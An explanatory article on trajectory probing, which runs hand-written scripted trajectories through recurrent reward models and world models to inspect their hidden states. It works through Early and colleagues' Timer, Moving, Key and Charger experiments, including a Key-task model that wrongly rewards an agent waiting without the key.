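# Testing what recurrent reward models and world models have learned by running scripted trajectories through them

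## How a scripted trajectory tests a model's memory

Trajectory probing is a way of checking what a neural network with a memory has learned. A *trajectory* is a sequence of environment states and agent actions over time. An investigator writes a *scripted trajectory* by hand, with chosen events in a chosen order, and runs it through the trained network. For example, an agent might walk to a key, pick it up and go on to a treasure. The investigator then looks at how the network's memory changes when the agent picks up the key. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* and tried it on five small tasks.

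### Reward models, world models and the need for memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can write a rule that rewards winning a board game, but would struggle to write one that rewards a graceful backflip or considerate driving. A *reward model* is a network that learns such rewards from judgements of behaviour, and an agent then learns to maximise its output.

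Many current reward models score text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a common design in which a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reads a prompt and a response together, and a linear layer converts the Transformer's representation of the final token into a single score. Reward models for agents that move through an environment can instead process the behaviour one step at a time and give a reward for each step. The sum of those rewards over a trajectory is the *return*.

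A *world model* is a network that learns to predict how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. A planner can test actions in the model before the agent takes them. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) warns that people use the term for different things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that jointly predict observations and actions. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

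Both kinds of model face tasks in which the present moment doesn't provide enough information. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example from mining. The agent must find equipment, then find either gold or platinum, then reach a marketplace, where it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The agent's presence in the marketplace doesn't show which reward it is due. Such a reward is *non-Markovian*, meaning that it depends on earlier events as well as on the current state and action. A small memory that records "nothing yet", "equipment", "gold" or "platinum" is enough to determine the reward when combined with the current situation.

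World models need memory mostly because their observations are partial. For example, a robot's camera does not show the room the robot has just left. Zhu adds that history can be useful even when the whole physical state is visible, because past transitions help identify how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

### The hidden state

A *recurrent network* keeps its memory in a *hidden state*, a vector of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, give the general form of the update, which (with the time index shifted by one) is

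h(t+1) = f(h(t), input(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state before step t, and f is a function that the network learns and then applies unchanged at every step. The input is the current state and action for a reward model, and typically the latest observation and action for a world model. If the agent collected a key at step 12 and the reward at step 60 should depend on that, the information can reach step 60 only through the 48 updates in between. Investigators therefore examine h to find out what the network has retained.

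Two designs of f are common. A *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, carries a second vector called the cell state alongside its hidden state, and uses input, forget and output gates to control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. A *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues proposed as a simpler alternative, has one vector and two gates. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an LSTM computes each update from the current input, its previous output and its previous cell state. A plot of the hidden state alone therefore omits part of what an LSTM carries forward.

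The GRU's arithmetic also shows how a memory can go wrong slowly. For each number in the hidden state, the unit computes

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate depends on the current input and the old hidden state. With z at 1 the number would stay put for ever. With z at 0.95 and the candidate at 1, a number that starts at 0 climbs to about 0.64 in twenty steps, although nothing has happened that it ought to record. The function that produces z approaches 1 without reaching it. A trained network may hold a fact almost perfectly, or it may leak, and the leak can depend on where the agent happens to be standing.

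Training does not necessarily reveal this. Early and colleagues gave their networks the return of each whole trajectory and no labels for the hidden state, so an update rule that was wrong for the task would have scored as well as a correct one if it produced the right totals on the training trajectories.

### Writing and running the script

The procedure has six steps.

1. *Name the true task state and its events.* In a key task the true state is a single bit, key or no key. A *task event* is a moment at which the true task state changes, and here the only one is the pick-up. Passing a time limit also counts as a task event, even though nothing visible happens.

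2. *Write trajectories that isolate each event.* Matched pairs work best. One script goes through the key zone and then stands in the treasure zone for twenty steps. Its partner takes a detour of the same length that misses the key, and ends with the same twenty steps. The final inputs are identical, so a difference in the hidden state at the end must come from the earlier history. A second pair with another detour guards against the chance that the network is responding to the route and not to the key.

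3. *Freeze the model.* The weights stay fixed, and every script starts from the same initial hidden state. World models with a random component need several runs per script. PlaNet, a model that learns environment dynamics from images, is one of these: the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that it combines deterministic and stochastic parts.

4. *Record the hidden state at every step*, together with the model's output at that step.

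5. *Plot the path of the hidden state, with the events marked on it.* Early and colleagues limited their networks to two-number hidden states, partly so that they could draw them directly. A vector of several hundred numbers needs a projection down to two or three, and the projection may discard the one direction that matters.

6. *Compare the path with the one that the true task state predicts.* The individual numbers in a hidden state have no agreed meaning, so the prediction has to be about regions. The investigator collects hidden states from many ordinary trajectories, colours each point by its true task state, and lays the scripted path over the result. In the key task the path should cross into the "key" region at the pick-up and stay there.

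That last comparison takes more care with a world model, because the observations in a script may not determine the true state. Zhu describes the ideal memory for such cases, the *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far. It too is updated recurrently. The old belief and the latest action yield a prediction, which the new observation corrects. If a script never reveals whether a door behind the agent is open, a hidden state between "open" and "closed" may be correct.

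A model passes a script when its hidden state moves to the right region at each task event and stays there until the next one, and its output is correct for the true state. It fails when the hidden state doesn't change at an event, leaves the right region later, or changes as if an event had happened when none did, and the output is also wrong. A pass covers only the events and durations in the script, so a model that retains the information that the agent has a key for 20 steps may still lose it after 80.

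Many results are neither. The hidden state may drift while the output stays correct, perhaps because the part of the network that computes the output is insensitive to changes in that direction. The change may spread over several steps, which makes it hard to tell whether it happened on time. Or the path may bend whenever the agent moves, because the hidden state encodes position as well as task state. The matched pair from step 2 usually resolves this last case. The other two need more scripts or a different kind of test.

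Researchers were plotting a network's memory alongside the state of its environment before they began scripting trajectories. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed the LSTM hidden states of a robot-control policy as heatmaps aligned with the position of a ball and the tilt of the maze it rolled through. The episodes came from running the policy from 12 starting positions at 10 levels of friction, so the policy's own actions determined which events occurred and in what order.

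### Two rules that ordinary data cannot separate

An invented example shows why it helps to control the events in a trajectory. Suppose a reward model's memory is a single number, m, which starts at 0, and the model gives a reward of m for every step in the treasure zone. It could have learned either of two rules for updating m.

- Rule A sets m to 1 when the agent collects the key, and keeps it there.
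- Rule B does the same, but also adds 0.05 to m, up to a maximum of 1, for each step that the agent spends in the treasure zone.

Rule A is the task as its designer meant it. Under rule B, time near the treasure gradually becomes a substitute for the key.

| Script | m at the end, rule A | m at the end, rule B | Return, rule A | Return, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then 20 treasure steps | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
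| No key, 3 treasure steps | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| No key, 20 treasure steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 |

Once the agent has the key, the rules agree at every step because m is already at its ceiling. No amount of data in which the agent always fetches the key first can therefore distinguish them. A more realistic test set might contain 1,000 trajectories, ten of which cross the treasure zone for three steps without a key, while the other 990 never enter it without one. Rule B's predicted returns for those ten are off by 0.30 each, so its mean squared error over the whole set is only 0.0009. Most people would consider that model good enough to use. On the twenty-step script, the same model's error is 10.5, and the plot of m shows the cause, which is that m rises steadily even though no task event occurs.

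A script that almost never occurs in the data can still be an important test of a reward model, because an agent will seek reward wherever the model gives it. Under rule B, an agent that walks straight to the treasure and stays for at least 20 steps earns only 9.5 units less reward than one that stays equally long with the key. If fetching the key takes ten or more steps that the agent could have spent at the treasure, skipping the key earns more, and the rare trajectory becomes the normal one. Early and colleagues found a similar failure in one of their trained models.

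A good average can hide a few bad steps, and tests of existing world models provide evidence of this. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, compared 60-step futures that world models had generated for Atari games with real futures under the same actions. They then replaced some generated steps with real ones to find out which steps had spoiled the predicted return. Replacing the steps around events, where the player earns a reward or the episode ends, removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen steps removed 17%. Event steps beat random ones in 39 of 44 combinations of a model and a set of games played. The pixel error of event frames was a median of 0.85 times that of other frames, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel error removed only 15% of the error in the return. These results are a reason to mark the events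 on a plot and examine the steps around them one by one, but they don't explain why the models went wrong, because Liu and Tang worked from generated frames and did not look at hidden states.

### Scripted trajectories and trained probes

The word "probe" causes some confusion because it has three meanings. Early and colleagues call their hand-written sequences probe trajectories, and Liu and Tang use "probe" for a real starting context with a fixed list of actions. In most work on the insides of neural networks, it means a *trained probe*, a small separate model fitted to predict a known quantity from hidden states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes it as a simple function, typically linear, that learns to read some human-interpretable aspect of the environment or data from a network's internal activations.

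A trained probe gives a numerical score instead of a plotted path, and it works on hidden states far too large to plot. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies trained probes to a GRU world model with 32 numbers in its hidden state, using driving sequences of 100 steps. The scores are R² values, the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect. For the vehicle's starting speed, R² falls from 0.984 at step 10 to 0.554 at step 99, which looks like a memory fading during the drive. For the final speed, it rises from 0.793 to 1.000.

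The trained probe scores 0.793 at step 10, when the network has not yet received the end of the drive and its hidden state cannot contain a record of the final speed. The probe must be relying on things that correlate with the final speed, such as the speed so far. A high score shows that a quantity can be predicted from the hidden state across the data in use, but the hidden state may instead be recording something else that usually accompanies that quantity.

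The same weakness appears in the invented example. A probe for "has the key" trained on data in which the key always comes before the treasure will score perfectly under both rule A and rule B, because the values of m are identical. The scripted trajectory separates the two rules by including treasure without the key, a case missing from the data. Running a trained probe on this keyless script can also show when the error occurs. Under rule B, the output of a probe that reads "key" whenever m exceeds 0.5 would change at the eleventh treasure step.

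Neither tool shows whether the network uses what its hidden state contains. Li and colleagues point out that one part of a network's internal state may represent a quantity perfectly well while the output depends only on another part. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, likewise separates the question of whether a variable can be recovered from a world model's internal state from the question of which of several possible routes carries it. Near the point where a second route became good enough to carry the variable, independent training runs of the same recurrent model gave different results, so a path plotted from one trained network may not match one from another. Finding out what the output depends on takes an *intervention*, which means deliberately editing the hidden state and checking whether later outputs change as expected. In the invented example,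 that would mean setting m to 1 by hand, with no key and no time near the treasure, and checking whether the model starts to give reward.

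## Reward models for the Timer, Moving, Key and Charger tasks

Early and colleagues mainly wanted to build better reward models, and they used trajectory probing to check what the finished models had learned. Reward modelling usually rests on the assumption that a person scores each step of a trajectory separately and adds up the scores. But someone who watches a whole video will often judge a late moment by what came before it. The 2022 models therefore allow for a memory, and the return becomes

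G = Σ R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1)), where h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the environment state, a(t) is the action and h is the true task state, which the environment state does not include. The function δ updates h at every step from a fixed starting value, and R gives the reward. In the Key task, δ changes h from 0 to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and R is 1 whenever the agent is in the treasure zone and h is 1. A reward model has to learn its own versions of R, δ and the starting value. A recurrent network is a natural choice for this because its update has the same form as the equation for h.

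The quantity h can describe something in the world or in the person judging. Early and colleagues give the examples of a personal assistant robot whose owner's mood varies from day to day, and a holiday planner that learns from star ratings, which depend heavily on the holiday's best and last moments. Events in the environment can change h, but h can't affect the environment. A key that makes treasure valuable therefore fits the equation, but a key that opens a door doesn't, because it changes where the agent can go.

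### Learning step rewards from totals

The only labels in the training data are the returns of whole 100-step trajectories. Early and colleagues recognised this setting as *multiple instance learning*, in which every training example is a "bag" of items and only the bag has a label. In pathology, for example, a slide is labelled as a whole, although the abnormal tissue may fill a small corner of the image.

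During training, the network processes a trajectory, outputs a reward for each step and adds them up. The loss is the squared difference between that sum and the labelled return. The gradient reaches every step's reward through the sum, then passes back through the hidden state to its earlier updates.

A network's error on total returns can show whether it remembers the key. Suppose one agent spends ten steps at the treasure without the key, for a return of 0, and another spends ten steps there with the key, for a return of 10. A network without memory must give the same reward v to all twenty steps. The best value is v = 0.5, which leaves an error of 5 on each trajectory. A network that remembers whether the agent has the key can fit both returns exactly.

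But totals don't determine the step rewards uniquely. A network could in principle count treasure steps in its hidden state, output zero for 99 steps and then output the entire return at the last one. Its loss would be as low as a correct model's. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, where they trained a model to find errors in a language model's reasoning, using only the correctness of the final answer as a label. When they used the highest error probability in a chain of reasoning as the prediction for the whole chain, the model soon produced meaningful outputs only at the last step. They took a maximum instead of a sum, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a model can fit the bag labels well even when its step values are useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* reports that dividing a bag's reward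 among its steps gets harder as the bag gets longer.

This is why Early and colleagues needed tasks with a known reward for every step.

### Four tasks on a square

All four tasks take place in a 1 × 1 square. At each step the agent moves 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stays put, and random noise disturbs its position. Each episode starts with the agent in one of two zones and lasts 100 steps. The reward model receives only the agent's two coordinates.

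| Task | True task state | Reward for a step in the treasure zone |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Number of steps so far | −1 up to step 50, then +1 |
| Moving | Position and direction of the treasure zone | +1 |
| Key | Key or no key | 0 without the key, +1 with it |
| Charger | Charge level, from 0 to 1 | The charge level |

In the Moving task, the treasure zone slides 0.02 per step and reverses at the walls, at about steps 20 and 60. In the Charger task, the bottom 30% of the square is a charging zone, where each step adds 0.02 to the charge until it reaches 1. A fifth task, a modified Lunar Lander game, has a larger state and longer episodes.

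The trajectories came from an agent that chose actions at random, and their returns came from the oracle reward, the program that defines the task. Random agents rarely spend long at the treasure, so most returns would have been near zero. To prevent this, Early and colleagues sorted trajectories into classes and discarded any new one whose class was full, until they had 5,000 per task. Timer classes were defined by the number of steps at the treasure before and after the switch, and Charger classes by the number of steps at the treasure and the average charge during those steps. Each class in these two tasks could hold at most ten trajectories. The Moving task had 101 classes, one for each possible number of steps at the treasure. The Key task had only three, which left a gap in its data that a scripted trajectory later revealed.

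### Four architectures and a two-number memory

Every model starts with a feature extractor, which uses a few ordinary layers to turn the two coordinates into 32 numbers, and ends with a head network that outputs a prediction. The four designs differ in what connects the feature extractor to the head network.

- The *Instance Space NN* has no memory. The head computes a reward from the current features alone, and the model adds up the rewards.
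- The *Embedding Space LSTM* passes the features through an LSTM. The head converts the final hidden state into a prediction of the return.
- The *Instance Space LSTM* applies the head at every step, so that its output is a reward, and adds up the rewards.
- The *CSC Instance Space LSTM* also does this, but its head receives the current features alongside the hidden state. The initials stand for "concatenated skip connection".

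The Embedding Space LSTM doesn't output step rewards directly. Early and colleagues computed them after training by applying the head to the hidden state before and after each step and taking the difference. RUDDER, a method from 2019, uses the same idea. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) says that RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final return from every partial trajectory, with an extra loss on these partial trajectories, and uses the change in the prediction as the reward for a step. The Embedding Space LSTM lacks that extra loss. Its head is trained only on final hidden states, so there's no reason to expect sensible outputs at earlier steps, such as step 30.

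The skip connection is the most important addition for interpreting the hidden state. Without it, the head receives only the hidden state, which must therefore encode both whether the agent is at the treasure and whether it has the key. With it, the head receives the agent's current position separately, so the hidden state needs to encode only history. The network may still encode position there, because nothing in the loss prevents it.

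Early and colleagues knew in advance that a hidden state of two numbers would be enough for these tasks, because the Moving task needs a position and a direction and the others need a single quantity. An investigator who doesn't know the true task state can't be sure that a hidden state of a given size is enough.

### Errors in the return and in the rewards

Early and colleagues trained each design ten times per task and measured the mean squared error on held-out trajectories. Each cell below gives the error in the return, then the error in the reward for a single step, both averaged over the ten runs.

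| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.24 / 0.068 | 7.764 / 0.011 | 7.783 / 0.025 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.151 / 101.8 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.689 / 0.037 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 7.313 / 0.263 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.628 / 0.005 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 0.605 / 0.073 | 5.307 / 0.026 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.125 / 0.001 |

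The memoryless network has by far the largest return errors, as expected if the tasks depend on history. The design with the skip connection has the lowest error in seven of the eight columns and is a close second on the Key return. Its typical return error, found by taking the square root, is about 0.8 on the Timer task and 2.3 on the Moving task, where a good trajectory earns more than 90.

On the Timer task, the Instance Space LSTM's return error is about 18 times smaller than the memoryless network's, but its reward error is slightly larger. On the Moving task, its return error is half as large and its reward error is about the same. The Embedding Space LSTM has a reward error of 101.8 on a task where every reward is −1, 0 or 1. The ambiguity in the totals is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, and checking only the returns would not have revealed it.

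### Training agents on the learned rewards

Next, Early and colleagues trained agents with the learned rewards. At every step the reward model updated its hidden state and computed the agent's reward. The agent observed both this hidden state and its own position. It needed the hidden state because position alone doesn't determine whether the treasure is worth visiting yet. The agents on these four tasks were Deep Q-Networks, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action, and they trained for 400 episodes. The oracle then scored their behaviour.

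Among agents trained with learned rewards, those using the skip-connection model did best and came closest to agents that had both the oracle reward and the true task state. Agents that had the oracle reward but not the true task state did poorly. On the Timer task, the skip-connection model produced better agents than the oracle did. Early and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden state was easier for an agent to exploit. This may be partly because the oracle's task state is a step count that climbs to 100, next to coordinates that never exceed 1, while every number in an LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1.

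These results are evidence about the hidden state, and in one respect they are stronger evidence than a plot. An agent that observes its position and the hidden state can time its entry into the treasure zone only if the hidden state contains the time in a usable form. The results also cover all ten trained models of each design, with one agent training run per model.

### Maps of the hidden state

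Early and colleagues drew a coloured map of the hidden states for each design, and the skip-connection model gave the clearest pictures. On the Timer task, the points lie along a curve in order of time, with fewer of them around step 50. Since every trajectory passes through every time step, the sparser points mean that the hidden state moves further per step there, which makes it easier for the head to output −1 on one side and +1 on the other. In the Moving map, the points are arranged by both time and the direction of the treasure. In the Key map, the points with and without the key form separate groups.

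The Key groups split further by the agent's horizontal position, which reflects its two starting zones. The starting position does not affect the reward, so the hidden state of even the best design contains more information than the task needs.

### The Timer and Moving scripts

Early and colleagues wrote four scripts for each task and ran them through a skip-connection model. The only event in the Timer task is the switch at step 50, so in every script the hidden state should cross from the "before" side of the map to the "after" side at that moment, wherever the agent is standing.

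In the best script, the agent enters the treasure zone at step 50 and stays, for a return of 50. In a second, it arrives about nine steps late and earns 41. The hidden state correctly moves first to the region for "after step 50, outside the treasure", then to the region for "after step 50, inside" when the agent arrives. In a third script, the agent enters about sixteen steps early, so it also collects negative rewards and ends with 34. The fourth is a stress test in which the agent enters on time but then jumps in and out before it settles. The hidden state jumps with it, but less distinctly near step 50.

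The predicted reward is blurred at the same point, taking two steps to change from −1 to +1 where the oracle's reward takes one. This matters little in practice, because an agent that follows the model would misjudge its entry by at most one step. But it illustrates the limits of a continuous memory. An LSTM has no built-in counter, so it has to distinguish step 49 from step 50 by a small movement of its internal state along a curve.

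In the Timer scripts, the hidden state also changes whenever the agent enters or leaves the treasure zone, although the true task state, a clock, doesn't change then. The hidden state encodes whether the agent is in the zone even though the model's skip connection makes this unnecessary.

In two scripts for the Moving task, the agent starts in the left and right starting zones and follows the treasure zone, earning 95 and 93 respectively. The hidden state correctly stays in the regions for "inside the treasure". In a third script, the agent passes in and out of the area the treasure sweeps over, and the hidden state moves back and forth accordingly.

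In the simplest and most informative Moving script, the agent walks to one spot and stands there for 96 steps while the treasure passes over it, for a return of 29. The input barely changes after the first few steps, so any later change in the hidden state must come from the network's own updating. The hidden state moves between the "inside" and "outside" regions as the treasure comes and goes, so the network has learned something about the motion of an object that never appears in its input. Its knowledge is approximate. The predicted reward is noisy around the left and right edges of the treasure zone, and this design's return error is larger on Moving than on the other three tasks.

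### The Charger scripts and the best time to stop

The Charger task poses a trade-off, because time spent charging is time away from the treasure. Suppose the agent needs four steps to travel, charges for c steps and spends the rest of the episode at the treasure. Up to c = 50, its return is

0.02c × (96 − c)

The return is largest at c = 48, where it is 0.96 × 48 = 46.08. The charge reaches its maximum after 50 steps, so further charging wastes steps. An agent that charges for 70 steps has 26 steps left and gets a return of 26.

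The calculation ignores the noise in the agent's movements, treats the route as fixed, and slightly underestimates the travel time. The scripts' returns are consistent with six steps outside the two zones, which makes the formula 0.02c × (94 − c) and the maximum 44.18, at c = 47. The table lists the scripts that Early and colleagues ran, with the charging steps calculated from the published returns.

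| Script | Charging steps | Final charge | Treasure steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 46 | 0.92 | 48 | 44.2 |
| Under-charged | 24 | 0.48 | 70 | 33.6 |
| Over-charged | 64 | 1.00 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Challenging | 30 | 0.60 | 50 | 30.0 |

The hidden state should move steadily while the agent charges, stop when the charge reaches 1, and stay constant while the agent travels to the treasure. Early and colleagues report that the charge level can be recovered from the hidden state. In the "challenging" script, where the agent leaves the charging zone and comes back, the path of the hidden state matches the agent's movements. The last two scripts have the same return but very different histories. A model could predict 30 for both and still track the charge incorrectly, and the path of its hidden state can show whether this has happened.

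The bend in the path between under-charging and over-charging probably marks the maximum charge, though they interpret it as the optimal charge level. The best moment to stop charging depends on how much of the episode remains, but the reward in this task doesn't, so a correct reward model only has to represent the charge. The charge stops rising after 50 steps, which is three steps from the optimum. A script in which the agent wanders for 20 steps before it starts to charge would separate the two explanations, because the best stopping point would fall to 37 charging steps while the maximum would still be reached at 50.

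### How much the plots can support

For every script on the Timer, Moving and Charger tasks, the reward model's output roughly matched what the true task state predicts. It did not match for a Key script in which the agent never collected the key, and this mismatch is the best evidence that the method can detect errors. If every plot had looked right, it would be hard to tell whether the models were good or the test was too easy to pass.

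The larger weakness is that Early and colleagues plotted only the best of the ten runs for each task, as measured by reward error. On the Timer task, the ten runs had a mean reward error of 0.073 and a standard deviation of about 0.05 (calculated from the reported standard errors), so the plotted model may be far better than a typical one. On the Moving task, the mean was 0.026 and the standard deviation about 0.006, so the best run was probably less exceptional. The plots show that a network of this design can learn a suitable hidden state, but not how often it does.

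Early and colleagues also compared the hidden state paths with the task by eye. In the Timer stress test, they write that the paths "somewhat mimic" the agent's movement. Another reader might call the same plot a failure, and there is no threshold to settle the question. With four scripts per task and no matched pairs, it can also be hard to tell whether a change in the hidden state reflects the task event or the agent's change of position.

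Programs supplied all of the labels, and a program can give a trajectory an exact value, such as 33.6. Early and colleagues note that people find comparisons easier than numbers, can label far fewer trajectories and make mistakes. Their experiments cover only the mistakes, which they simulated by swapping the labels of up to half of the trajectories. The skip-connection model usually remained the most accurate. With one exception, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless network trained on correct labels.

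Human labels would create a more serious problem for the scripts than for the training, because the points on the maps are coloured by the true task state. When h is the mood of a robot's owner, the investigator doesn't know its true value and can't colour the points. The investigator could still script visible events and check whether the hidden state responds to them, but couldn't say which response would be correct.

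### Scoring agreement across all ten runs

A numerical score would address both the selection of runs and the judging by eye. The procedure below is a suggestion, and Early and colleagues did not use it.

Each of the ten trained models needs its own set of hidden states, recorded from held-out trajectories and paired with the true task states. At every step of a script, the current hidden state is read as the most common task state among the twenty recorded hidden states nearest to it. For a continuous quantity such as the charge, the reading is the average of the twenty recorded values.

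The score should separately report the share of steps with a correct reading, the delay at each task event, and the number of changes that occur without an event. The share of correct steps can hide important errors on its own, since a model whose reading changes at step 53 instead of step 50 would still be right on 97 of 100 steps. The worst of the ten runs should appear next to the median. An untrained LSTM would make a good control because its hidden state also changes when its input changes, which may account for some of the agreement.

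This reading is a simple form of trained probe. Like other trained probes, it can be wrong about situations missing from the recorded trajectories, because the nearest points may belong to the wrong task state. The model's predicted rewards on the same scripts provide a check, since they can be compared with the correct rewards from the oracle.

### Later work with human labels and larger models

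*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the 2022 study as one of the few that drop the usual assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Later researchers have used the study's models more than its scripted trajectories.

In the closest follow-up, *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the skip-connection LSTM, doubled its hidden dimensions and trained it on comparisons instead of returns. For each comparison, one of the researchers watched two three-second clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, and the model learned to give that clip the larger total reward. Kim and colleagues compared this LSTM with a memoryless model and with a Transformer of their own design, which also learns how much weight to give each moment.

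The LSTM did much worse after the change to human labels on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot has to get through a maze. Agents trained on its rewards scored 38.97 on average when a program made the comparisons and 24.29 when people did. Agents trained on the Transformer's rewards scored 50.00 and 49.35. About 80% of the LSTM's drop comes from one of the four datasets, where the score fell from 67.00 to 20.13 and varied widely between runs, so the average makes the problem look more general than it was.

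The experiment can't show that the LSTM's memory failed to retain what people cared about, because the two sets of labels rewarded different behaviour. The human labellers marked down a robot that had flipped over or was facing the wrong way, which the program ignored. Kim and colleagues plotted the Transformer's rewards and weights over two recorded clips, but not the LSTM's hidden state. They found that the weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped. Like trajectory probing, this lines up a model's internal quantities with events by eye, but the clips came from existing data, and a Transformer has no hidden state that it carries from step to step.

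Jia and colleagues applied multiple instance learning to much larger language models, with three and seven billion parameters. They object to adding up step scores because the sum gives every step equal credit for the outcome. Addition suits the Charger task because its return is a sum, but a single false step can invalidate a proof, so addition is wrong there. Their alternative gives more weight to the steps that the model predicts are most likely to be wrong. They tested it by checking whether it located errors in written solutions, which doesn't require plotting the model's internal state.

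Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which an agent with a memoryless reward model failed to learn. This task would suit a scripted test with human labels, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, and an investigator can count those without asking the labellers. Scripts with one, two and three rotations would show whether a recurrent reward model's hidden state encodes that number.

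## A Key-task model that rewards an agent without the key

Only one of the scripts Early and colleagues ran on the four square tasks exposed a clear error. That script was for the Key task, and the model that failed it had the lowest reward error of the ten they trained for that task.

The key zone is near the bottom of the square, and the treasure zone is directly above it, with a four-step gap between them. The agent earns a reward for steps in the treasure zone only once it has the key.

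### The four Key scripts

On the map for this task, the hidden states from ordinary trajectories form four regions, one for each combination of whether the agent has the key and whether it is in the treasure zone.

In two of the scripts, the agent fetches the key as quickly as possible, walks to the treasure and waits there until the episode ends. One script begins in the left starting zone and the other in the right. In both, the hidden state jumps from "no key, outside" to "key, outside" when the agent picks up the key, then to "key, inside" when it reaches the treasure. The two hidden-state paths differ mainly at the start, because the hidden state also encodes where the agent began. Passing these scripts is only weak evidence that the model has learned the right rule, since the faulty rule B in the earlier two-rule example would also pass them.

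Another script sends the agent through the treasure zone before it has the key. The hidden state correctly moves to "no key, inside", so the network doesn't treat every contact with the treasure as a sign that the agent has the key.

In the script the model fails, the agent walks to the treasure without the key and stays there for the rest of the episode. The true task state never changes, but the hidden state drifts from the correct "no key, inside" to "key, inside", where the model has learned to reward treasure steps. The agent's position barely changes during the wait, so the drift must come from the network's own updates. This trained network makes the kind of error that Rule B was invented to illustrate.

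### How the average error could be 0.001

On the Key task, models of this design had a mean squared error of about 0.001 in the reward for a single step. The test trajectories came from the same random agents as the training data. Early and colleagues report keeping 10% of the data for testing in their preliminary experiments. The same split here would give 500 test trajectories, or 50,000 steps, and a total squared error of about 50. A model could reach that total by giving an undeserved reward of 1 on 50 steps, all during a single long wait without the key, and being exactly right on every other step.

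The return error sets a tighter limit, because it sums the errors within a trajectory before squaring them. It averaged 0.391, or about 196 in total over 500 trajectories. One trajectory with 50 points of undeserved reward would add 2,500 to that total, and one with only 14 points would account for all of it. Unless the plotted model's return error was much worse than average, its test set can't have contained a long wait that went wrong in this way. The low error is accurate for the trajectories in the test set, but none of them resembles the script that failed.

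Random agents would hardly ever produce such a trajectory. The treasure zone is two steps wide in each direction, so from any point inside it, three of the five actions keep the agent inside: staying put, one of the two horizontal moves and one of the two vertical moves. If we ignore the noise, a random agent has a 0.6 chance of remaining at each step. It can leave and come back, but only about one visit in 27,000 lasts another 20 steps.

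The failure matters because an agent that seeks reward might well wait for the drift instead of fetching the key. It may do little damage in this task, since fetching the key takes no more than about ten steps and the treasure then gives reward at once, while an agent without the key must wait. If the key were 40 steps away, skipping it could become the better choice under the same faulty model.

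### The suspected cause

Early and colleagues suspect the way they assembled the data. They sorted the random trajectories into three classes and set a share for each:

- 25% in which the agent never collects the key
- 25% in which it collects the key but doesn't then reach the treasure
- 50% in which it reaches the treasure after collecting the key

No class of data was defined to include visits to the treasure without the key. Such visits could occur by chance, but half of the data had to include steps at the treasure with the key. Time at the treasure was therefore correlated with having the key, and the network may have learned to treat it as evidence that the agent had the key.

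They describe the error as *causal confusion*, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) defines as a model's learned dependence on spurious correlations in its training data. As evidence, they cite *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). In one of its simulated tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. Most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant better feeding. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, and the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. The model still ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs of trajectories correctly. Agents trained on its rewards fed the person in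 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for agents trained on the true reward, but the model gave more than twice as much reward to the agents trained on its rewards.

This case closely resembles the Key task because in both, the test data have the same gap as the training data. One important difference is that the signed distance was part of the reward model's input, where an investigator could look for it. The Key model's input does not include the time spent at the treasure, so the network can only have built it up in its memory.

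Early and colleagues did not retrain the model to test their explanation. They write that a fourth class might have reduced the problem, but they call it "key_no_treasure", which is already the name of one of the three existing classes. From the context, they must mean a class for treasure without the key.

Their results give a reason to doubt that this would be enough. If every treasure step in the data had come with the key, position alone would have determined the reward, and the network without memory could have predicted the returns almost perfectly. Instead, its return error was 7.764, about twenty times that of the skip-connection design. Short visits without the key must therefore have been fairly common, which would also explain why the model handles the premature visit correctly. The data lacked long visits without the key and, by the same calculation as before, long unbroken visits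 with it.

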